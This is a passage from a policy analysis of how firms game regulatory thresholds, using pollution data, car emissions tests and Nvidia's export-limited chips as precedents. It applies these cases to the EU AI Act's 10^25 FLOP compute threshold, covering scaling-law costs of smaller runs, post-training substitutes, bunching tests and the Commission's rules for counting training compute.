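The AI Act has no equivalent of the synthetic minor rule. A developer that plans to train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP makes no binding commitment to stop there. A synthetic minor rule for AI would require the developer to declare its compute limit in advance, log the training run and accept a penalty for exceeding the limit. Regulators could then check whether the developer kept to the limit, although the limit would reduce risk only to the extent that compute reflects risk.

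Ito and Sallee cite one study that found farmers keeping their livestock operations small to stay under the size limit in a federal environmental rule. Another looked for the same behaviour under the Clean Air Act, which exempts small plants in polluted counties, and found no sign of it. Firms had instead moved to counties with looser rules. So a lack of bunching at a threshold may only mean that firms have found a better way to avoid the rule.

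### Readings that improved while the air did not

Chinese cities report a daily air pollution index, and a day that scores no more than 100 counts as a "blue-sky day". According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, from 2003 a city needed blue-sky days for at least 80% of the year to qualify for a national environmental award, and the government raised the target to 85% in 2007. The cities supplied the readings themselves, and the number of blue-sky days also affected officials' chances of promotion.

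*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examines confidential daily pollution readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. In about half of the cities, the distribution of readings for PM10, a measure of airborne particles, had a sudden break at the blue-sky cut-off. The distributions for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide had no such break. PM10 was usually the pollutant that decided whether a day counted as blue, so officials had little to gain by changing the other two.

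Cities could also get more blue-sky days honestly, such as by temporarily closing factories or banning cars. Ghanem and Zhang argue that these measures would produce more days below the cut-off but not a sharp break there, because officials can't control the weather and so can't bring a day's pollution to just under a chosen number. A sharp break therefore suggests that somebody changed the readings. The suspicious readings were also more common on days with little wind and good visibility, when pollution would linger but a false figure would be hard to notice.

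This reasoning works only for quantities that people can't control precisely. An AI developer can choose its training compute as exactly as a Japanese carmaker chooses a car's weight, so a cluster of models just below a compute threshold could arise without any dishonesty. Test scores, like the weather, are harder to control, so many scores just below a capability threshold would be a stronger sign of selective reporting.

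Ghanem and Zhang describe their evidence as suggestive because they had no independent readings to compare with the official ones. The American embassy in Beijing had run its own monitor since 2008, but that monitor measured finer particles that the Chinese standard didn't yet cover. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated that manipulation accounted for 4% to 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year.

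According to Ghanem and Zhang, the national assessment in 2006 to 2010 gave a city up to 20 points for air quality, rising from zero at 30% blue-sky days to full marks at 85%. One extra blue-sky day was therefore worth only about a tenth of a point. But officials could change a reading slightly with almost no effort, and they could do it on many days a year.

### Cars that passed in the laboratory

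Europe's fuel-consumption figures for cars came from a laboratory test in which a professional driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds on a treadmill. Until 2007 no European policy depended directly on the results. The EU then announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each carmaker's new cars, and several countries tied car taxes to the same test. Carmakers would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle if they had left their cars unchanged.

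Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the test results with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers bought over about twelve years. For cars made before 2007, the gap was small and fairly stable. It then grew quickly, and by the 2014 model year it exceeded 50% on average. At that gap, a car officially rated at 4 litres per 100 km would use more than 6. Reynaert and Sallee calculated that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

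The drivers were not typical, because most had company cars and employers who paid for the fuel. That might explain why they used more fuel than the test predicted, but it wouldn't explain why the gap suddenly began to grow. The pattern was also similar for all carmakers.

Much of the gap came from leeway in the test procedure. Carmakers could remove optional equipment, tape over seams in the bodywork and overinflate the tyres, or tune the engine for the exact series of speeds in the test. Outside companies ran the tests, but the carmakers paid them. American test rules were much more explicit about the condition of the car. The European test had been used for about ten years before the carbon rules, and its results were reasonably reliable while little depended on them. A benchmark that has predicted a model's abilities well so far could also become less reliable once legal duties depend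 on the score.

In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming left car buyers better off even when they fully believed the test results. Gaming misled buyers about how much fuel they would use, but it also saved carmakers the cost of meeting the standard honestly, and competition led them to pass on part of this saving in lower prices. Regulators therefore can't count on customers to expose this kind of gaming. A business that gets an AI model earlier or at a lower price because the developer avoided some duties has little reason to complain.

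In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test. The emission controls worked fully during the test but less well on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment.

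Taping a seam exploited loose rules, while the software was fraud, but both made a car look cleaner in the test than on the road. The fuel records and the portable equipment exposed the carmakers because they showed how the cars performed in ordinary use. AI developers can produce a similar gap between test results and ordinary use without deceptive software, by making little effort to bring out a model's full ability when they test it.

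### Chips cut to fit the export rules

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, required a licence for any chip that reached two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip could perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips.

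Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 GB/s. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia had a replacement for China, the A800. It had the same processing speed but its links ran at 400 GB/s, so it needed no licence. Nvidia then did the same with its newer H100 and sold the result as the H800.

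| Chip | Processing figure | Links to other chips | Memory speed | What Nvidia lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | Original product |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | Links, for the 2022 rule |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Original product |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Links, for the 2022 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | Processing, for the 2023 rule |
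| RTX 4090 | about 5,285 | No dedicated link | 1.0 TB/s | Original product |
| RTX 4090D | about 4,708 | No dedicated link | 1.0 TB/s | Processing, for the 2023 rule |

Slower links matter because training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips keep calculating while data travel between them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, and the model came close to the best American ones of its time. The 2022 rule had let Nvidia lower the link speed, the limit its customers could most easily work around.

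BIS rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the limit on links, renamed the processing figure total processing performance (TPP), and made a TPP of 4,800 enough to require a licence. It also introduced performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop chipmakers from avoiding the rule by selling several small chips in place of one large one. A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more at moderate densities, or 1,600 or more at higher densities.

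The H20 fits narrowly within these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP 2,368, about 1.3% below 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold for chips with a TPP above 1,600. It has only 15% of the H100's processing power, so it is much worse for training. But it kept the H100's fast links and has faster memory. Memory speed is often the main constraint when a model generates text, so the H20 remained useful for running existing models.

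The RTX 4090D is a graphics card for gamers, with 11% fewer processing cores than the ordinary 4090 and a TPP about 2% below 4,800. Its density of roughly 7.7 is well over the limit for a data-centre chip. The density tests don't apply to chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, so the 4090D's exemption also depended on how Nvidia classified it.

Nvidia did all this openly, and its chips complied with the rules. In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit, she would control it the next day. The government took about 16 months to control the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. It relented that summer. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences case by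 case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s, which added memory speed, a feature Nvidia had kept high in the H20, to the formal test.

### Renting the chips instead

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting them abroad. The October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it didn't specify whether this covered renting the chips to such a company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and that data centres there rented computing power to customers in China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject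 to the export rules. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule always prohibited this kind of rental.

A new rule replaces this ambiguity with a threshold for whole data centres. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence for chips if they know the data centre will give a company from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements.

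This kind of threshold limits how fast a company can compute, while the AI Act's threshold concerns how much compute goes into one model. A cluster of 750 H100s running at 40% of maximum speed, a typical rate in training, would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations. A company could therefore stay within the export limit and still train a model that the EU presumes to carry systemic risk, though competitors with more chips would get there much sooner.

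BIS has tried to stop companies from splitting their use between sites by adding together "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that a licence is also needed when a data centre uses the chips to train models for the restricted companies. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

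The rule still relies on companies to decide, in the first instance, whether two data centres are linked and who ultimately owns a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, so whether the rule applies can depend on how a customer describes its work. An independent record would help. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. A data centre running thousands of undeclared chips would find them hard to hide, because they would add to its electricity use.

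### What carries over to AI models

There are too few AI models near a threshold for a bunching test. People could see what Nvidia was doing without one, because Nvidia published the specifications of a chip that was 1.3% below a limit. Chip buyers need those specifications, but people who use a language model don't need to know its training compute, so developers can keep it secret without losing customers. A regulator with access to developers' records could examine each model near a threshold individually, which no tax authority can do for every taxpayer.

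AI developers can outpace regulators even more easily than carmakers could. Japan's weight classes stayed in place for years, and carmakers adapted to them as they redesigned their cars. Nvidia responded to the first chip export rule in about a month, but BIS took a year to revise it. AI developers often replace a model within months, so if a regulator took a year to close a gap, many of the models that had used it would already be out of date. The European Commission can designate an individual model without first rewriting the threshold, but this helps only if it notices the model in time.

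The largest difference between cars and AI models is how easily outsiders can measure what matters. Drivers' fuel purchases eventually revealed how much the cars really used, but an AI model's risk leaves no such record. Years without a serious incident could mean that a model is safe, or that nobody has yet tried to misuse it. Training compute is a physical quantity that leaves some trace in cloud bills and electricity records, but outsiders' estimates of it have errors many times larger than the margins by which the H20 and the RTX 4090D stayed under their limits.

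## Training a model just under a compute threshold

A developer that plans a training run slightly above 10^25 FLOP can avoid the presumption of systemic risk by making the run slightly smaller. This changes the model itself. Whether it makes sense depends on how much worse the resulting model would be, which researchers can roughly estimate from studies of how compute affects language models.

### The price of a smaller run

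In training, a language model predicts the next token of a text, and its loss measures how far off the predictions are. Part of the loss, called the irreducible loss, never goes away because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next token. The rest, called the reducible loss, falls as developers use larger models and more text.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers trained over 400 models of different sizes and used the results to design a larger one called Chinchilla. In the notation of *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), their formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens is

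L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. A developer with a fixed amount of compute C has to divide it between a larger model and more text, and at the best division the formula simplifies to

L − E = K / C^s, where s = αβ / (α + β)

K is a constant. The 2022 exponents, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, give an s of about 0.155. Cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore multiplies the reducible loss by (1.1/0.9)^0.155, a rise of about 3%. Cutting a run from 5 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP raises the reducible loss by about 28%.

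Later researchers corrected the exponents, though the corrections make little difference here. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted it badly. One of the original researchers confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) contains another fit to the Chinchilla models, with s fixed at one-sixth.

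| Fit | s | Rise in reducible loss, 1.1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 | Rise in reducible loss, 5 × 10^25 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla law (2022) | 0.155 | 3.2% | 28% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 0.178 | 3.6% | 33% |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) | 0.167 | 3.4% | 31% |

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP trains a model of about 303 billion parameters on 6.1 trillion tokens. A run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP trains one of about 274 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth fewer of each.

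The percentages in the table apply only to the reducible loss, which is already small in models this large. The fit in *Neural Scaling Universality* puts the total loss of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at about 1.88, of which 1.76 is irreducible. With five times as much compute, the total is about 1.85. These losses mean that the smaller model gives the correct next token a probability of 15.3% on (geometric) average, and the larger one gives it 15.7%. Researchers who fit a formula to the total loss therefore get much smaller exponents, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists one of about 0.05.

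These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiment. Training the largest of the 400 models on the most text used in the experiment would have taken about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/200 of the European threshold. There is some reason to trust the extrapolation, because OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on a set of computer code.

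*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, assuming an optimistic rental price for chips. At that price, the smaller cut in the table saves $1.4 million and the larger one saves $28 million. If the developer sized its run sensibly, the last few per cent of compute were worth barely more than they cost, so it loses almost nothing by giving them up.

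### From loss to risk

Regulators care about loss only as a rough indicator of danger. Heim and Koessler describe imperfect correlations between compute and loss, between loss and capabilities, and between capabilities and risk. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although the largest models recovered on some of these. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss falls gradually, partly because many tests give credit only for an exactly right answer. The risk from a given ability depends on who wants to misuse it, whether defenders can use it too, and how well institutions cope with an attack.

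Nobody can say how much a 3% rise in reducible loss changes the risk a model poses. For most abilities, the effect is probably too small for a test to detect.

### Does less compute mean less capability?

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game. If a developer trains the same kind of model in the same way with less compute, it gets a weaker model that poses less risk, which is what the regulator wanted. By contrast, a developer might change a model's benchmark score without much effect on what the model can do. They recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and deciding on safety measures only after testing what those models can do.

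The argument works well for developers far above the threshold. The compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so a developer that cut a run from 5 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP would fall more than a year behind that trend. Few companies would accept that delay to avoid some evaluations and reports. But a cut from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP would set a developer back less than two months.

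Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute does not reliably track capability. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Better data, better training methods and new architectures reduce the compute needed for a given result. She concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

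Her examples are less damaging than they look because they compare parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. Chinchilla itself is better evidence for her point. It used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times as much data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, yet a rule based on compute would have treated the two models alike. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) counts this kind of rebalancing between parameters and data as an efficiency gain and derives the equivalent increase in compute.

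Heim and Koessler reply that algorithmic progress is gradual and isn't circumvention. A developer with a better method could also use it on a larger run, so staying below the threshold still means building a weaker model than it could have built. They are right about incentives, but the loss in capability is temporary. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given loss every year. A developer that cut its run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP could match the larger model about three and a half months later with another run below the threshold.

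Whether this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to identify the most advanced current models, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP will usually lag behind one trained with ten times as much, since both developers benefit from better methods. If it is meant to cover models with a fixed dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a weapon, more of them will fall below it every year. The AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones, which favours Heim and Koessler's view. Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to anyone who treats 10^25 FLOP as a boundary between safe and dangerous models.

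In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues answer Hooker's objections one by one. They concede that smaller models will catch up, but point out that the Commission can still designate such a model as carrying systemic risk. Heim co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent assessment of his earlier paper.

### Computing time spent after the main run

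Since 2024, developers have found more ways to make up for a smaller training run. A model usually learns from a huge body of text in pre-training, and the developer then improves its behaviour and particular skills in post-training. Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. A year later, Erben and colleagues noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of its compute budget for R1 on post-training.

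R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the post-training methods behind such models let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and leaving post-training unchanged. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

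For the larger cut in the table, the estimate implies that a developer that planned to pre-train with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could match the planned model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and another 5 × 10^23 of post-training, even though the scaling law predicts a serious loss of ability for a run that small. The total is just over half the European threshold. The developer could get a still better model by applying the new methods to the full run, but Epoch AI explains that this is harder because post-training a large model takes more experiments, time and suitable data. A company may therefore give up little, for a while, by staying under the threshold.

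A developer can also let the finished model do more computing for each answer, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best. Heim and Koessler, and separately Hooker, cite an estimate that techniques applied after pre-training, including this kind, can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Even a fivefold gain would offset a cut from 5 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute rules and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference, the computing a model does when people use it. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold. One is heavy use of inference, and the other three involve reusing or enlarging existing models.

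Erben and colleagues leave inference out of their compute count, reasoning that it happens after the developer's work is done. They would include it only where a developer uses it during training. This keeps the count manageable but leaves a gap.

How much the gap matters depends on who uses the model. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference with every answer, so a company with millions of daily users would find it expensive to replace training with longer thinking. Someone who needs only a few very good answers would hardly notice the cost. Most of the misuse that worries regulators, such as planning one attack on a computer network, requires only a few such answers.

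### Looking for bunching among real models

No published study seems to have tested for bunching at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Since training compute varies by factors of ten, an economist running such a test would use bins that each cover a doubling. Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP has 25 with a numerical estimate. Nine of these fall between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten between 2 and 4, four between 4 and 8, and two above 8.

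The list has no gap just above the threshold. Six of the 25 models have estimates from 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the range developers would have avoided if they were trying to stay under the threshold. But this is weak evidence about the AI Act's effect, because the list ends in mid-2025 and the duties began that August. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, so a cautious developer could have reacted early, but it had no legal reason to.

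Estimates near the threshold are also less certain than they look. Inflection AI reported using 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, but such a round number may reflect a budget or a wish to impress. For its successor, Inflection-2.5, the company said only that it had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Combined with Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, this gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI made the reasonable assumption that a better model had taken at least as much compute as its predecessor, so it listed Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP, which moved the model across the threshold.

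Estimates based on benchmark scores cause a worse problem because they infer compute from performance. A developer that stayed below the threshold and still built a strong model would appear above it, which hides the behaviour the test is meant to detect. An economist would have to discard these estimates and keep only figures that come from the developer or from details of the training run. Epoch AI rates nine of its 25 estimates as high-precision.

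Even perfect figures would not help much with so few models. If nine models fall within a doubling of compute, a smooth curve would put about three between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If avoidance doubled this to six, nobody could be confident that avoidance was the cause, because chance alone would produce six or more about one time in twelve. The lower European threshold of 10^23 FLOP has hundreds of models around it, but Epoch AI counts only notable ones with enough public information. It warns that the total number of published models at that level could easily be four times higher than its projections.

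The compute used to train frontier models also grows fourfold a year, so a developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP for one model may need to go well past the threshold for the next. The models in any cluster below the threshold would therefore keep changing. The existing list may be most useful as a baseline. If a regulator later found many more models just under 10^25 FLOP than the earlier pattern would predict, and no similar change just under an arbitrary figure such as 3 × 10^25, that would be reasonable evidence that developers were responding to the law.

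Developers could settle some of these questions by publishing their compute and their reasons for choosing it, but few do. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods and compute. The reported compute for Movie Gen, Meta's video generator, is slightly under the 10^25 FLOP threshold. That alone doesn't show that Meta was trying to stay below it, and the model came out before the duties applied.

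### GPT-5 and the commercial reasons for a smaller model

Until 2025, each whole-numbered generation of GPT used about 100 times more training compute than the last. Had GPT-5 continued the pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so on these estimates both models were below the American threshold of 10^26. Someone who knew only the law and these estimates might suspect that OpenAI was deliberately staying under the threshold.

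The commercial explanation is much better. OpenAI faced fierce competition, and Anthropic's models had been beating its models at writing code. An Epoch AI analyst quoted by Transformer believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which he calls "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. New post-training methods offered faster gains than another huge pre-training run, but OpenAI lacked the time, data and computing capacity to apply them at GPT-4.5's scale. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

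The timing also makes it less likely that OpenAI was avoiding a threshold. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Executive Order 14110 was no longer in force, and state laws with a threshold of 10^26 were coming but had not taken effect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Only the final training run shrank, and Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with the next flagship model.

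Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate. A study of bunching at the American threshold would therefore find many leading models somewhat below it for reasons unrelated to the law. To identify a legal motive, a regulator would need internal documents, such as a plan for a larger training run that the company cut after its lawyers read it.

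### Models that perform too well for their declared compute

A regulator can check whether a developer's declared compute figure is plausible. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring two calculations of training compute, one from the number of chips and how long they ran, and the other from the number of model parameters and training tokens. Honest calculations can differ by a factor of two. They consider a difference of more than a factor of ten implausible and therefore evidence of non-compliance. However, both calculations rely on information from the developer, who could carefully falsify it so that the results agree.

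Their other check applies the scaling laws in reverse, to estimate from a model's benchmark scores how much compute would normally produce them. A model that did unusually well for its declared compute would trigger an investigation. The regulator would not need access to trade secrets, and it could use the same method to look for undeclared models.

Epoch AI has tried to estimate models' training compute from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve to the scores of models with known compute. To estimate the compute of another model, it read off the value that matched the model's score on each curve and took the median. It tested the method on models whose compute it knew but had left out when fitting the curves.

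| Model held back | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The developer of Qwen-2.5 72B could have truthfully declared 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and still come under suspicion. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24 would be safe, because the understatement is far smaller than the method's average error of 2.2 times. The check could expose a developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24, but even this gap is only slightly larger than some of the errors Epoch AI considers possible.

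A false alarm would still be useful. If the declaration turned out to be honest, the regulator would have found an unusually capable model below the compute threshold, which is the kind of model the Commission's designation power is meant to cover.

Reasoning models complicate the check. Epoch AI did not apply its method to them, because their scores depend partly on how much computing they do for each answer. A regulator would need separate curves for them, with computing time held fixed, and would have to refit every curve as training methods improved. The check also relies on the developer wanting high scores, which may not be true of a developer that expects an investigation.

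### Compute and the five questions

Compute has a mixed record on the five questions for judging an indicator. The burden takes effect all at once at 10^25 FLOP, and it weighs more on a $7 million run than on the much larger runs of the leading laboratories. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, since 10^25 would catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk. This would spare the smaller firms, but companies with bigger budgets would then be tempted to train just under the new threshold.

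Developers can also aim precisely for a point just under a threshold. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has a high-confidence estimate of its compute between a few days and two weeks before training starts, when it commits the chips. A moving threshold would make this harder. Hooker proposes one that adjusts to a percentile of the models released that year, and Erben and colleagues discuss setting it at a tenth of the largest known run. Developers would then have to guess where the threshold would be when their models were ready, including those that weren't trying to avoid it.

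Cutting training compute to stay under a threshold noticeably reduces a model's capability only when the cut is large, and new post-training methods have made even large cuts less damaging. Compute is therefore harder to game than a single benchmark score, but for any developer already close to the threshold, it is easier to game than Heim and Koessler's argument implies.

Outsiders could check the figure better than they do now. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because they bill for this. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues are unsure whether the AI Act gives the Commission access to these records. A developer could also split its work between several cloud companies, or use its own data centre.

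A developer may be able to change what it reports without changing the model, depending on how the rules define their terms. Hooker pointed out that a developer could avoid Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. The general threshold, which is a thousand times higher, would then apply. The definition of training compute is also open to interpretation. For example, if a large model generates the training data for a small one, Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the large model's compute.

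## What counts as training compute

Developing an AI model takes more compute than the final training run. The developer also runs experiments, trains helper models, generates data and does work that fails and is discarded. Determining whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP requires deciding which of these operations to count, and the total for the same model can be several times larger under one choice than another.

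In a hypothetical project, a developer trains a large teacher model and never releases it. The teacher writes text to train a smaller student model, and the developer keeps this text private. The developer abandons the first student training runs after they go wrong. A later run works, and after some post-training the developer puts the student on the market.

| Part of the project | FLOP | Narrow count | Commission's count | Project-wide count |
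|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post-training the student | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing the private text | 2 × 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Failed runs | 4 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 3 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **7.5 × 10^24** | **9.5 × 10^24** | **4.35 × 10^25** |

The student is below the European threshold on the first two counts and more than four times over it on the third. The narrow count follows the advice of Erben and colleagues, the Joint Research Centre's outside experts.

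What counts as training compute mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act. Pre-training then made up 90% to 99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data (material that a model has generated) and reasoning training, and regulators often don't count the compute these use.

### The Commission's rules

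The European Commission explains how to count training compute in an annex to its 2025 Guidelines. The Guidelines do not bind companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that isn't publicly available, they count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples they discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. If a developer merges several models, or starts from another model's parameters, it adds the compute that went into those earlier models.

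Developers may leave out compute used for evaluations, for research that helped only by teaching their staff something, and for failed experiments in generating synthetic data. They may also leave out compute used to train a teacher model or auxiliary models such as reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. Compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if the data are public, because they may be indistinguishable from other public data.

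All this applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. The student in the example therefore has an official total of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the lower threshold and 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk threshold.

A developer can sometimes lower its training compute total without changing the model. If it published the text its teacher model generated, 2 × 10^24 FLOP would no longer count. But competitors could then train on the text too, so few developers would publish it just to lower their total.

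The boundary between discarded data and failed experiments is easier to exploit. Suppose the teacher writes ten batches of text at 2 × 10^23 FLOP each, and the developer keeps only one. The developer counts 2 × 10^24 FLOP if the ten batches were a single effort from which it picked the best, but only 2 × 10^23 FLOP if the other nine were failed experiments. The Commission's example of the 100 samples favours the first reading, but an inspector would have only the developer's own notes to determine which description was true.

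Training in stages doesn't help a developer stay under the threshold. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and it counts any later work by the same developer as part of that model, even after release. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it and later trains it with another 2 × 10^24 has crossed the threshold and must notify the Commission. If a different company does the later training, the one-third test for modified models applies.

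### Two formulas and a 30% margin

Developers may estimate their compute from the hardware they used or from the model's design. The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H each chip's peak operations per second, and U the share of that peak the chips reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained an image generator for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, the training used about 10^23 FLOP.

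The other formula multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For large models that use every parameter on every token, the result is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

A developer may use any estimation method if, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If it reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin is 2.85 × 10^24, so the true total could be 1.23 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

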